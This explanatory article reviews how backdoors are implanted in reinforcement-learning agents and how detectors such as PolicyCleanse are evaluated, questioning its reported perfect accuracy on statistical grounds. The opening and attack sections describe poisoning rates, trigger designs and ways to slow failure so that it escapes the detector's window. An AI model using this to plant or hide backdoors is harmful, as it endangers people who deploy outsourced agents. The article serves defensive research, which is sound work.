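# Testing backdoor detectors on AI agents: can a detector separate every trojaned agent from every clean one?

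## Trojaned agents, clean agents and how a detector is scored

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that someone trains into a machine-learning model and that a particular input, the trigger, activates. Security researchers first showed the attack on image classifiers, where a small mark on a traffic sign can make a model classify one sign as another. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) extended the attack to agents, which are models that observe an environment and choose actions in it. An agent with a backdoor is called trojaned, and one trained without a backdoor is called clean or, in some papers, "benign".

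The attack matters to anyone who uses an agent that someone else trained. Training takes a lot of computing and trial and error, so users often outsource it or download a finished model. Ordinary testing will not reveal a backdoor if its trigger never comes up. A detector examines the whole agent before use and returns either a verdict (trojaned or clean) or a probability that the agent is trojaned. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) reported a detector that separated every trojaned agent from every clean one in simulated competitive games. The significance of such a result depends on where the agents came from and what the researchers counted.

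### One network, two policies

Reinforcement learning trains an agent through rewards. At each time step, the environment, such as a game or simulator, produces a state, the agent picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and moves to a new state. The agent's policy is the rule that maps its observations to actions, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected sum of rewards. For an Atari agent, the observation can be the screen image. For the simulated four-legged robot called an ant, the observation in a running game is a list of 122 numbers and the action is a list of 8, one for each joint. Both policies are neural networks, and a person cannot tell from the weights what the agent will do in a situation nobody has tried.

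A trojaned agent has two policies in one network. Guo and colleagues write it this way, where s is what the agent observes:

π_T(s) = π_fail(s) if the trigger has appeared, and π_win(s) otherwise.

The formula comes from *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021), which designed an attack for two-player games. A user who read the code would find a hard-coded switch, so *BACKDOORL* trains a single network to imitate recordings of a hard-coded agent. The agent plays many games, some against an opponent that shows the trigger and some against one that does not. The recorded states leave out the flag for "trigger shown", so the network has to pick up the trigger from its effect on the observations. The network also has a memory of earlier steps, because the agent has to go on failing after the trigger is over. That memory fades, so the failing policy has to lose quickly. *BACKDOORL* therefore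 trains that policy to minimise the usual reward, with an extra penalty for every step. The resulting ant lost after 223 steps on average, against 266 for an ant that did nothing.

That attack uses an action trigger, a sequence of moves by another agent, here the opponent, that reaches the trojaned agent only through normal play. Wang and colleagues mostly had the opponent stand still for a moment. An observation trigger is placed directly in what the agent observes. Kiourti and colleagues used a patch of 3×3 pixels in the upper left corner of an Atari image. In one version of their attack, whenever the patch was present during training, they set the reward to +1 if the agent took the action they wanted and to −1 if it took any other. Poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training states (0.025%) was enough to implant the backdoor.

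An attacker with an observation trigger needs a way to alter the agent's input, while one with an action trigger only needs to take part in the agent's environment. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an attacker on the road can drive a car in front of a self-driving car's camera but cannot make a landmark disappear. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) treats the patch as a special case of a trigger sequence, one step long. Longer sequences give a detector that has to search for the trigger far more possibilities to cover. The attacks that Guo and colleagues tested used triggers of 25 steps by default. For a simulated ant, that is a string of 200 numbers, each of which can take any value in a range, and the defender does not know the length in advance.

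### The steps of a detection experiment

Experimenters test a detector on agents they trained themselves, so they know which ones are trojaned. The largest such collection comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Its evaluation team trained 19,264 models, roughly half of them with trojans, according to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Most were image, language or security models, and a minority were reinforcement-learning agents. To trojan an agent, the team trained it partly in the normal environment and partly in an altered one, where the trigger was present and the reward favoured the bad outcome over the good one.

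The team then divided most of its collections into three sets. It released the training models with their labels so that competing groups could use them to build detectors. It kept the test models on a closed server, where the detectors ran without their makers watching. It held back a third set because groups could submit a new version about every twelve hours and might raise their test scores by trial and error. A reference set is a set of labelled agents that a detector learns from or that its makers use to set its threshold. A detector's results on its reference set are weak evidence of how it will perform on unseen agents.

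Before anyone runs a detector, the experimenters have to check that the backdoors work. Kiourti and colleagues state three conditions in terms of expected reward:

- Without the trigger, the trojaned agent earns nearly the same as a normally trained one.
- With the trigger, the trojaned agent earns far less.
- A normally trained agent earns nearly the same whether the trigger is there or not.

A backdoor trigger must also leave clean agents unaffected, a condition that is easy to forget. If a grey square or a motionless opponent disrupts clean agents too, then the agent is naturally sensitive to it and the attacker has planted nothing.

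A simple check comes from Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, who trojaned agents for the Atari game Boxing by reversing the sign of the reward whenever the trigger was active. Their agents averaged a reward of 52 in clean play. With the trigger the average fell to −60 for the agent that saw images, whose trigger was a greyed-out corner, and to −66 for one that read the game's memory. Nobody would doubt that those backdoors work. The check for Wang and colleagues' action triggers, over 1,000 games in each environment, gives a more mixed picture:

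| Game | Trojaned agent wins, no trigger | Trojaned agent wins, trigger shown | Normal agent wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, ants | 49.9% | 23.8% | 51.0% |
| Run to Goal, humanoids | 47.1% | 9.9% | 47.4% |
| You Shall Not Pass, humanoids | 49.9% | 17.0% | 49.5% |
| Sumo, humanoids | 28.1% | 10.9% | 35.5% |

The triggered ants still won almost a quarter of their games, so the backdoor makes failure more likely but not certain. The Sumo agent was noticeably weaker than a normal one even without the trigger, which a careful user might spot. In Run to Goal with humanoids (two-legged figures), the trigger turned most games into ties, and the agent lost less often with the trigger (20.8%) than without it (52.2%). Whether this backdoor works therefore depends on whether failure is defined as losing or as not winning. The normal agents' figures come from games between two normal agents, so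 they don't show how a normal agent would fare against the trigger.

Wrong labels distort a detector's score. If training fails to implant a backdoor but the agent is still labeled trojaned, a detector that correctly calls it clean is charged with a miss. Clean agents that play badly can cause false positives. Reese and colleagues describe these as a major issue throughout TrojAI, because detectors kept picking up ordinary errors by badly trained models. Some clean models also have a natural weakness, an input that makes them fail although nobody planted it, which can look just like a backdoor from the outside. The team responded by requiring high accuracy before releasing a model. It left out 28,235 models that either fell short of that standard or were surplus. The requirement makes the labels more trustworthy, but it also means that the clean models in the test behave better than clean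 models in general.

The detector runs only after that. Some detectors examine the agent's weights. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained a simple statistical classifier on the weights of labelled models. For a new model, it outputs the probability that the model is trojaned. Other detectors play against the agent and search for a trigger. Chen and colleagues, for instance, accept any input sequence that reliably makes the agent fail as a valid trigger, even if it differs from the attacker's. An input that causes the bad behaviour without matching the attacker's trigger is called a pseudo-trigger. Finding one is enough to classify the agent as trojaned, provided that the failure comes from the backdoor.

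### Scores for agents and scores for searches

The last step is to compare the detector's verdicts with the agents' labels. The false positive rate is the share of clean agents that the detector calls trojaned, and the miss rate is the share of trojaned agents that it calls clean. If a test has 50 agents of each kind, and the detector flags 2 clean agents and misses 5 trojaned ones, its false positive rate is 4% and its miss rate is 10%. The overall accuracy, 93%, combines the two kinds of error, and it would change with the proportion of trojaned agents in the test even if the detector stayed the same.

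Many detectors return a number between 0 and 1, and an agent counts as trojaned if its number is above a chosen threshold. ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, scores a detector without requiring a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned agent gets a higher number than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 1 means that every trojaned agent ranks above every clean one, and guessing gives 0.5.

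A detector with a perfect AUC can still make errors if its threshold is badly chosen. Suppose three clean agents score 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, and three trojaned agents score 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. The trojaned agent scores higher in all nine pairings of a trojaned agent with a clean one, so the AUC is 1. With a threshold of 0.75, the detector makes no mistakes. With the natural-looking threshold of 0.5, it flags all six agents, so its false positive rate is 100%. With a threshold of 0.85, it misses one of the three trojaned agents. The user has to find a good threshold using labelled agents that resemble the ones to be judged.

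Cross-entropy scores the probabilities themselves. If the detector assigns an agent probability p of being trojaned, the penalty is −ln p when the agent is trojaned and −ln(1 − p) when it is clean. The score is the average penalty over all agents, so lower is better. A detector that assigns 50% to every agent scores 0.693. Assigning 90% to a trojaned agent adds a penalty of only 0.105, but assigning 90% to a clean agent adds 2.30, and 99% adds 4.61. The six agents above give an average of 0.55, only slightly better than assigning 50% to every agent, even though the detector ranks them perfectly.

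In practice, too, a detector can score well on AUC and poorly on cross-entropy. In one TrojAI round with reinforcement-learning agents, Huster and colleagues' classifier reached an AUC of 1.00 and a cross-entropy of 0.08. In a later round with such agents, its AUC was still 0.89, but its cross-entropy was 0.69, about the same as answering 50% for every agent. TrojAI initially used cross-entropy as its main measure. According to Reese and colleagues, teams then spent much of their time adjusting their probabilities, and learned to clip them so that no single confident error could ruin the average. The programme eventually switched to AUC, which was sensible for comparing detectors, but a user who needs a yes or no for one agent still has to choose a threshold.

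Guo and colleagues introduced the trigger detection success rate (TDSR) for detectors that search for triggers. It is the share of seeds on which the detector finds one. A seed is a number that determines an environment's random starting conditions. The detector repeats its search on many seeds because a trigger that works from one starting position may not work from another. The TDSR therefore measures how often the search succeeds, while the false positive rate and the miss rate measure how often the detector misclassifies agents.

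Suppose a detector is run with 50 seeds on each of two trojaned and two clean agents. It finds a trigger on 6 seeds for each trojaned agent and on none for the clean agents. Its TDSR on the trojaned agents is only 12%, but if an agent counts as trojaned when any seed yields a trigger, the detector classifies all four correctly. Guo and colleagues use this rule, so they can claim 100% accuracy even with triggers found on as few as 11.6% of seeds.

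The rule makes misses unlikely because each seed is another chance of a hit. If every seed had an independent 12% chance of a hit, ten seeds would catch a trojaned agent 72% of the time and fifty seeds 99.8% of the time. More seeds also make false alarms more likely. If a clean agent produced a false hit on only 1% of seeds, a search over fifty seeds would flag it as trojaned about 40% of the time. Real seeds are not fully independent, since they all involve the same agent, but adding seeds still raises both probabilities. A detector that relies on a single hit therefore needs a false-hit rate per seed very close to zero. That rate can only be measured on clean agents, because a high TDSR on trojaned agents is no evidence of it.

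### How much zero errors can prove

A detector that makes no mistakes on a test may still have an error rate above zero. For example, a detector that wrongly flags 2% of clean agents on average has a 36% chance of passing a test on 50 clean agents without a false alarm, since 0.98^50 is about 0.36.

The usual way to express this is a confidence bound. If the true false positive rate is p, the chance of no false alarms on n independent clean agents is (1 − p)^n. The bound is the value of p at which that chance is 5%; at any higher rate, the chance is smaller. The bound equals 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 50 clean agents, the number that Guo and colleagues used for each type of agent and environment, it is about 5.8%. For 200 it is about 1.5%. To lower the bound to 1%, a detector would need to raise no false alarms on 299 clean agents. To lower it to 0.1%, it would need to raise none on 2,995.

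Pooling results from several games is a valid way to get a larger sample, but the bound then applies to the average false positive rate across the games. If a detector makes no errors on 50 clean agents in each of four games, the upper bound on that average is about 1.5%, while the bound for any single game is still 5.8%. The same formula bounds the miss rate, with the number of trojaned agents in place of the number of clean ones.

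A false positive rate of 5.8% would be tolerable in a test where half the agents are trojaned, but trojaned agents are presumably rare outside the laboratory. If a user screens 1,000 agents, of which 10 are trojaned, a detector with this rate that catches all 10 will also flag about 57 of the 990 clean agents. Only about 15% of the flagged agents would then be trojaned. A test with no false positives on 200 clean agents would lower the limit to 1.5%, or about 15 false alarms. These rates are the highest that the tests leave open at this confidence level, and the detector may well be better. But a test on 50 clean agents is too small to show whether an alarm is probably true or probably false.

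All of this holds only if the agents come from the same population as the tested ones and the detector's makers fixed its settings before the test. If they tuned the settings on the test agents, the perfect score is partly a result of that tuning, and the formula no longer applies. If the test left out badly trained clean agents, as TrojAI's did, the bound doesn't cover false alarms on such agents. A change of population can make a detector much less accurate. Huster and colleagues' classifier had an AUC of 0.96 in one TrojAI round on models that find objects in images. In another round on the same task, where the test models differed from the training models in their distribution and their triggers, its AUC fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. An attacker can also choose a kind of backdoor that the test never included.

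## PolicyCleanse: the test on ant and humanoid agents

*Backdoor Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, 2022) first described PolicyCleanse in February 2022 under the name TrojanSeeker, and the published version appeared at a computer-vision conference in 2023. The detector looks for the kind of action triggers that *BACKDOORL* implants. Guo and colleagues tested it only on that attack and its variants, because they knew of no other effective backdoor attack on agents in competitive games.

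### The games and the agents

The test used three physics-simulator games that OpenAI had released for research on competing agents. In Run to Goal, two agents start face to face on a flat surface, and the first to reach the finish line on the opposite side wins. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a line behind a blocker, which wins by stopping the runner. In Sumo, two agents face each other in a ring, and an agent wins if it has touched its opponent and is still standing when the opponent falls. According to Wang and colleagues, the game is a tie if a Sumo agent falls before its opponent has touched it.

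A humanoid has 17 joints, compared with the ant's eight, and it observes 395 numbers at each step in Sumo and 380 in the other two games. Guo and colleagues used humanoids in all three games and ants in Run to Goal (they left out Sumo with ants). They tested 50 trojaned and 50 clean agents for each of these four combinations of game and body, or 200 of each in total.

Every trojaned agent had its own randomly chosen trigger. This made the test more varied than the original attack experiments, in which the opponent mostly stood still. The trojaned agents also differed in what they did once triggered:

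- The standard *BACKDOORL* agent switches to a policy that someone has trained to lose quickly.
- The "random" agent starts making random moves.
- The "dummy" agent stands still.

In an earlier version of the paper, Guo and colleagues gave the share of poisoned recordings, which teach a trojaned agent to fail, as 20% or more. A 20% share makes a rather weak backdoor in ants. When Wang and colleagues varied the share in Run to Goal, ants trained on 20% poisoned recordings still won 40.7% of their games after seeing the trigger, compared with 26.0% for ants trained on 40%. Normal ants won about half of their games against each other.

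The clean and trojaned agents differed in more than whether they were poisoned. Guo and colleagues trained the clean agents by ordinary reinforcement learning and the trojaned agents by imitation of recorded games. Every trojaned agent's network also had a memory of earlier steps, while the clean agents' networks had one only in Sumo, not in Run to Goal or You Shall Not Pass. These differences affect how much one can conclude from the results on clean agents.

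### Training an opponent to set off the backdoor

PolicyCleanse does not need the agent's weights or any information about its training, but the user must be able to run the agent in its environment and see its observations and rewards. This is easy in a simulated game, but a user who downloads an agent for a real task may not have a simulator that computes the right rewards.

PolicyCleanse relies on a difference between an agent that has been outplayed and one whose backdoor is active. Guo and colleagues had the failing policy and the normal policy each play against an opponent that moved at random, and plotted their accumulated rewards. The two policies looked alike at the first step, but after about 40 steps the failing policy had clearly fallen behind. A normal agent should do well against a random opponent, so an agent that keeps losing reward against one is suspicious.

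The detector turns this into a search with the following steps:

1. It freezes the target agent, which goes on playing but no longer learns.
2. It fixes a seed, so that every attempt starts under the same conditions.
3. It lets a new opponent play against the target for N steps. N is 40 for ants and 10 for humanoids. At each step the opponent's reward is the target's reward with the sign reversed.
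4. It makes the opponent stand idle for another 50 steps and adds up the target's rewards during that time.
5. It checks whether the target has collapsed. If so, the opponent gets the reward that the game normally gives for a win, and if not, the penalty for a defeat.
6. It adjusts the opponent's policy to earn more and starts the next attempt.

Written as a formula, the opponent's policy is trained to maximize

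−Σ γᵗ R_T(t) + γᴺ R_S, with the sum running from t = 0 to N − 1.

Here R_T(t) is the target's reward at step t, and R_S is the win reward or defeat penalty from step 5. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ set to 0.995, a final reward after 40 steps keeps 82% of its weight, so what happens after the opponent stops moving still strongly affects its reward. The first part of the formula rewards the opponent for hurting the target immediately. The second part rewards it for moves that continue to affect the target after it stops moving, which is how a backdoor works in an agent with a memory.

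The opponent learns through proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes a policy in small steps. Its small network has two layers of 64 neurons. It has no access to the real trigger and no examples to copy, so it has to find by trial and error which moves make the target fail.

The search can succeed because ordinary actions that resemble the trigger can also make a trojaned agent perform badly, a property Guo called "trigger smoothness". The opponent therefore only has to come close enough to the trigger, and it normally finds a pseudo-trigger instead of the exact sequence of 25 moves, which would be hopeless to find this way.

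For humanoids, the opponent had only 10 steps (N = 10) in which to set off the backdoor, so it could not have reproduced the whole default trigger, which lasted 25 steps. Wang and colleagues had already found that humanoids can learn to respond to very short triggers. With a five-step trigger, trojaned humanoids won 11.2% of their games in Run to Goal and 27.8% in You Shall Not Pass. Ants with a five-step trigger still won 40.9%, which is consistent with the longer N that the detector uses for ants.

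Guo and colleagues chose N partly by trying the detector on a set of trojaned agents kept separate from the test agents, which was good practice. But trojaned agents can only show which value of N finds the most triggers. They would also have needed a separate set of clean agents to learn whether that value causes false alarms.

### What counts as a collapse

The detector uses one rule for ants and another for humanoids. For ants, it compares the target's reward during the idle period with the rewards that the same agent earns when its backdoor is inactive. The comparison uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect. If x₁, …, xₙ are the rewards from normal attempts and m is their median, then

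MAD = median of |xᵢ − m|, and anomaly index of x = |x − m| / (1.4826 × MAD).

The constant 1.4826 scales the index so that, for normally distributed data, an index of 1 corresponds to one standard deviation. The detector classifies the opponent's moves as a trigger if they lower the target's reward enough for the index to reach 4.

Suppose an ant earns 88, 94, 100, 104 and 112 in five normal idle periods. The median is 100, and the distances from it are 12, 6, 0, 4 and 12. The median of those distances, the MAD, is 6. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives about 8.9, and four times that is about 36. The opponent has found a trigger if it lowers the ant's reward to 64 or below.

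Only a test on clean agents can show whether an index of 4 is strict enough. If the rewards followed a normal distribution, only about one ordinary attempt in 30,000 would fall that low by chance. But the opponent makes thousands of attempts and learns from each one how to push the reward lower, so the usual probabilities don't apply. The user can compute the threshold from the target agent itself, without a reference set of clean ants.

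For humanoids, the detector uses a simpler rule and accepts a trigger if the target falls. Guo and colleagues reason that a trojaned humanoid has to fall to lose. The rule is reasonable, since a humanoid can barely do anything useful on the ground, but it doesn't always match the rules of the game. In Sumo, a humanoid that falls over untouched only ties, yet the detector still counts the fall as a collapse.

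How long the agents take to lose helps explain why two rules are needed. Wang and colleagues measured this for agents with the fast-failing policy and for agents that did nothing. In the table, the detector's window is the N steps of play plus the 50 idle steps.

| Game | Detector's window | Steps until a fast-failing agent loses | Steps until an idle agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, ants | 90 | 223 | 266 |
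| Run to Goal, humanoids | 60 | 54 | 110 |
| You Shall Not Pass, humanoids | 60 | 63 | 72 |
| Sumo, humanoids | 60 | 40 | 61 |

Wang and colleagues' agents faced normal opponents rather than an idle one, so the comparison is only approximate. Still, an ant clearly can't be expected to lose within the 90-step window, so the detector has to detect the start of a failure from the rewards. A fast-failing humanoid loses around the end of that window or earlier, and it can fall over well before the game is decided.

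### Triggers on every trojaned agent and on no clean one

Guo and colleagues ran the search on 500 seeds, training a new opponent for each, and called an agent trojaned if they found a trigger on even one seed.

After 2,000 rounds of training, the detector had found triggers on at least 11.6% of the seeds for trojaned ants (58 of 500) and at least 36.6% for trojaned humanoids (183 of 500). It found none on clean agents. Guo and colleagues conclude that, with many seeds running in parallel, PolicyCleanse identifies trojaned and clean agents with 100% accuracy within 2,500 rounds. With so many seeds, the low rate for ants matters little, and finding no triggers on clean agents is the harder result to achieve.

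Dummy and random agents were harder to detect than the standard ones. This probably explains why the lowest success rate was much higher, at 46.7%, in the earlier version of the paper, which tested only standard *BACKDOORL* agents. Guo and colleagues attribute the difficulty to weaker backdoors, since the dummy and random agents failed at most 39.4% of the time as ants and 75.9% as humanoids. The detector's short window may also have contributed, because an agent that stands still takes longer to lose in every game, as the table shows.

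The dummy and random ants had a failure rate of 39.4% after the trigger, while Wang and colleagues' normal ants lost 46.0% of their games against each other. If Guo and colleagues measured failure in the same way, their dummy and random ants lost no more often after the trigger than a normal ant does, and an attacker would have little use for such a backdoor. The detector could still find it, because its rule for ants is based on a drop in reward and doesn't require a defeat. But the agents labelled as trojaned in this part of the test would then be ones that behave oddly after a trigger, not necessarily ones that fail.

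Guo and colleagues also checked whether the pseudo-triggers had the same effect as the real ones. When they showed both to trojaned agents, the agents' rewards declined in a similar way. They then plotted the moves using t-SNE, which arranges complicated data on a flat map so that similar items lie close together. In all four games, the pseudo-triggers were clearly separate from ordinary moves. For humanoids, the pseudo-triggers lay close to the real trigger, as one would expect if the search had found the backdoor. The result for ants was less clear, because the real trigger lay on the border between ordinary moves and pseudo-triggers.

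In an appendix, Guo and colleagues argue that the pseudo-triggers do not exploit a natural weakness, mainly because the same search found nothing on clean agents. The argument would be stronger if the clean and trojaned agents differed only in the backdoor. In three of the four games, the clean agents had no memory, so they responded only to what they currently observed. Once the opponent stopped moving, its earlier moves could affect them only through the positions and speeds of the two bodies. Those moves could not leave them in a lasting internal state, which is the kind of effect the idle period is meant to reveal, so these agents could not fail in one of the ways the detector looks for.

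The training method could also matter. An agent that learns by imitation sees only the situations in its recordings, and it may do badly when an opponent moves in a way that none of them contains. This may have happened in Sumo, where Guo and colleagues remark that the trojaned agents were so sensitive that moves noticeably different from normal ones were very likely to set them off. The backdoor may respond to far more than its trigger, or agents trained by imitation may be fragile in general. Testing clean agents with a memory, trained to imitate games without any triggers, would help to tell these explanations apart. If the detector didn't flag those agents either, the evidence that it finds backdoors would be much stronger.

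The false positive rate is uncertain for agents that have a memory. The only clean agents of this kind in the tests were the 50 Sumo agents, and no errors on 50 agents is still consistent with a rate of up to 5.8%. These results don't imply that the detector simply recognised the type of network, because it has no access to the weights and it did find moves that made the trojaned agents collapse.

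### Trigger length, idle time and computing cost

Attackers can choose how long their trigger is, so Guo and colleagues varied its length from 10 to 50 steps without changing the detector's settings. The detector worked across this range but found longer triggers on a larger share of seeds.

A longer trigger can be easier to detect even though it has more moves, because the opponent doesn't need to guess them all and the backdoor is usually stronger. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with ants, the trojaned agent won 31.7% of its games with a trigger of 10 steps, 16.5% with 30 steps and 5.0% with 100. An agent that reacts strongly to its trigger probably also reacts to more sequences that resemble it. With ants, a shorter trigger would make detection harder but weaken the attack. With humanoids, the attack would lose less strength, because triggers of five steps already work well on them.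 Guo and colleagues didn't try triggers that short, which would make a harder test.

Guo and colleagues varied the idle period from 20 to 60 steps for humanoids, using 50 agents and 60 seeds, and counted an agent as detected if any seed produced a trigger. Detection became more accurate as the period grew longer and was best at 50 steps. They report the same pattern for ants. With a shorter period, the detector stops before the failure is visible. An attacker who knows this can try to make the agent fail more slowly.

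The experiment also affects how far the perfect score can be trusted. Guo and colleagues say they chose 50 steps "empirically". If they used the same 50 agents here as in the main test, they picked the setting partly because it worked on the test agents, and the miss rate on new agents could be higher than the test suggests. The experiment measured only how many backdoors the detector found. A longer idle period also gives a clean agent more time to stumble, and a curve for clean agents would have shown whether that happens.

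Searching for triggers takes much more computing than running a classifier on an agent's weights, because the search has to train a new opponent from scratch for every seed and every agent. An attempt takes 90 simulated steps for an ant and 60 for a humanoid. Even with only one attempt per round of training, 2,000 rounds on each of 500 seeds would take a million attempts, or 90 million steps for one ant. The searches are independent, so a user with enough processors can run them all at once, and Guo and colleagues report that far fewer seeds are sufficient. A user can also stop at the first trigger, since one is enough to judge the agent trojaned. But the search of a clean agent has to run to the end on every seed, so if most agents are clean, most of the computing goes into searching them.

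### From "all the trojan agents" to "accurately"

The two versions of the paper summarize these results differently. In the abstract of the first, Guo wrote that the approach could "correctly distinguish and mitigate all the trojan agents" across various agents and environments. In the abstract of the published version, Guo and colleagues claim only that their methods "can accurately detect Trojan agents". The published abstract gives one number, and it is for mitigation, which means retraining a trojaned agent so that its trigger stops working. Agents repaired with their method had a winning rate at least 3% higher than agents repaired with existing methods.

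The published version still contains the stronger claim. In the introduction, Guo and colleagues still write that PolicyCleanse distinguishes all trojaned and benign agents, and in the results section they still report 100% accuracy. They do not explain the new wording. By then they had added the dummy and random agents, on which the search succeeded less often, and an experiment with an attacker who adapts to the detector. "All" fairly described the agents in the main test, but it no longer covered every trojaned agent they had built.

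## What the perfect PolicyCleanse score rests on

Guo and colleagues call an agent trojaned if they find a trigger on any one of 500 seeds, yet they found none in any clean agent. How much that proves depends on which clean agents they tested and how thoroughly they searched them for triggers.

### One hit on any seed

Suppose the search runs on K seeds and the results are independent. If it finds a trojaned agent's trigger with probability p on each seed, it misses the agent only when all K seeds fail, so the miss rate is (1 − p)^K. If it produces a false hit on a clean agent with probability q on each seed, the agent passes only when no seed produces one, which has probability (1 − q)^K. The false positive rate is therefore 1 − (1 − q)^K.

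The table applies these formulas to the lowest success rates in the main test, 11.6% for ants and 36.6% for humanoids. The 0.1% false-hit rate is invented for illustration.

| Seeds (K) | Trojaned ants caught (p = 11.6%) | Trojaned humanoids caught (p = 36.6%) | Clean agents flagged (q = 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6% | 36.6% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 30.9% | 74.5% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 70.9% | 99.0% | 1.0% |
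| 60 | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 5.8% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 39.4% |

Testing 60 seeds per agent is enough to detect nearly all of the trojaned ants. Testing 500 detects hardly any more, but at a false-hit rate of one seed in a thousand, it raises the share of clean agents flagged from about 6% to 39%.

Differences between agents are still a reason to use more seeds. Guo and colleagues plot median success rates, so the search may have worked on far fewer seeds for some agents. If an agent's hit rate is 1%, a search on 60 seeds would miss it 55% of the time, and a search on 500 seeds would miss it less than 1% of the time.

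If each of the 50 clean agents in a game went through all 500 seeds, PolicyCleanse ran 25,000 searches on them without a false hit. If the searches were independent, q, the chance of a false hit in one search, is probably below 0.012%. With 500 seeds per agent, the false positive rate could then still be as high as 5.8%, the same limit that follows from counting 50 clean agents with no false positives. With 60 seeds, the limit would be only 0.7%.

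The clean agents may not have gone through that many searches. Guo and colleagues report that 2,500 iterations take about six hours on NVIDIA 2080 Ti graphics hardware. If that covers a single seed, 25,000 searches would take about 17 years of machine time for each game. Either the six hours cover many seeds running in parallel, or each clean agent got fewer than 500 seeds. In the second case, the 5.8% limit would apply only to the smaller number of seeds, and the false positive rate at 500 seeds could be much higher.

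Requiring triggers on at least five of the 500 seeds would have been a safer rule. The weakest ants, with 58 hits, would still be well above that threshold. A clean agent with a false-hit rate of 0.1% would reach five hits only about 0.02% of the time, compared with a 39% chance of at least one. But the stricter rule helps only if false hits are scattered at random over the clean agents. A clean agent with a real weakness could produce hits on many seeds, and it would be flagged as trojaned under either rule.

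### Why three seeds seemed to be enough

In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues tested how many seeds the detector needs. For each of 50 trojaned agents, they drew K seeds at random 1,000 times and counted a draw as a success if at least one seed had produced a trigger. With one seed, the detector succeeded about 80% of the time in three of the games. It caught every backdoor when given three or more seeds.

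These two findings are consistent. If one seed works 80% of the time, all three fail only 0.8% of the time (0.2³), and a 99.2% success rate looks like 100% on a graph. But they aren't consistent with the 11.6% rate from the main test, at which three seeds would catch only 31% of the ants.

Dependence between seeds can't explain the gap, because the experiment drew the seeds at random. If the search finds a trigger on 58 of an agent's 500 seeds, three random draws will miss all 58 about 69% of the time, whatever those 58 have in common. With a single seed, the accuracy is the agents' average TDSR. So the 80% and the 11.6% must come from different agents, different amounts of training or different games.

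The choice of agents is one likely source of the discrepancy. The main test included the harder "dummy" and "random" agents, while the seed experiment may have used only standard *BACKDOORL* agents. The lowest success rate for standard agents in the earlier version of the paper was 46.7%. At that rate, three seeds would catch about 85% of trojaned agents, which is closer to a perfect score but still short of it.

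The length of the search probably matters too. The 11.6% is the figure after 2,000 iterations. Chen and colleagues, who reran PolicyCleanse on humanoids, attribute the original 80% to searches of 3,000 episodes. With 1,000 episodes they found triggers on 60.9% of seeds, and at that rate searching from three seeds would find a trigger in 94% of agents.

The 80% applies to three of the four games. The fourth could be Run to Goal with ants, where the search was least successful, but it is hard to see how three seeds could then catch every backdoor in that game. It could also be Sumo, where the trojaned agents reacted to almost anything and one seed may have been enough. Most likely several of these differences combine.

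Because of this discrepancy, someone who relied on this experiment and ran only three seeds would miss more than two thirds of agents like the weakest ants in the main test. Sixty seeds would be a better choice. The experiment included no clean agents, but using fewer seeds can't create false alarms, because a clean agent that gave no hits on 500 seeds would give none on any 60 of them.

### Clean agents of a different kind

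The clean and trojaned agents differed in more than the backdoor. The trojaned agents were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a type of recurrent network, and learned by imitation. In Run to Goal and You Shall Not Pass, the clean agents were feed-forward networks, which have no memory, and learned by reinforcement. Both kinds had two layers of 128 neurons, so size was not a factor.

A detector that reacted only to imitation training, or only to recurrent networks, would have scored 100% in these three combinations of game and body without detecting the backdoors themselves. That is an extreme possibility, but Wang and colleagues say an LSTM's memory can last hundreds of steps, so a strange observation could still be disrupting a recurrent agent's behavior at the end of the detector's 50-step idle period.

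Each group's architecture was a natural choice on its own. The attack only works on agents with a memory, and for the clean agents Guo and colleagues followed the designs that came with the games. These choices cause a problem only when the two groups are compared.

A control group would settle the matter with fairly little effort. An experimenter would train the same LSTM by the same imitation procedure, on the same number of recordings, but replace the games in which the agent fails after the trigger with games in which it keeps trying to win after the trigger. The control and trojaned agents would then have seen the same opponents and would differ only in how they had learned to respond to the trigger.

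If PolicyCleanse found triggers on these controls as often as on trojaned agents, the perfect score would reflect how the agents were trained. If it found them less often, that frequency would be the false positive rate for imitation-trained agents, which is useful to know because users may download clean agents trained this way. If the controls failed, testing recurrent agents trained by reinforcement learning and feed-forward agents trained by imitation would show why.

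General fragility would not explain why the pseudo-triggers for humanoids resembled the real trigger, but the evidence for ants is less clear. Chen and colleagues found that random moves set off trojaned ants on 58.6% of seeds, almost as often as the opponents trained by PolicyCleanse did (59.5%). Trojaned ants evidently respond to far more than their trigger. This sensitivity makes an attack easier to detect, but imitation training alone could also cause it.

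### The two Sumo games

Sumo with humanoids should have provided the fairest comparison, because the clean agents there were also LSTMs, though they still learned by reinforcement. But the trojaned agents also behaved worst in this game. Guo and colleagues found that even an untrained opponent's moves could make them fail. They suspect that the agents had overfitted to the normal opponent in their recordings, so any unusual move disrupted them.

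A user could probably discover such an agent without a special detector. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tested ordinarily trained Sumo humanoids against opponents that moved at random or not at all, and those opponents won less than 1% of the games. A humanoid that collapses in front of a randomly moving opponent would stand out in the same test. Catching the 50 trojaned Sumo agents, a quarter of all trojaned agents in PolicyCleanse's main test, was not much of an achievement.

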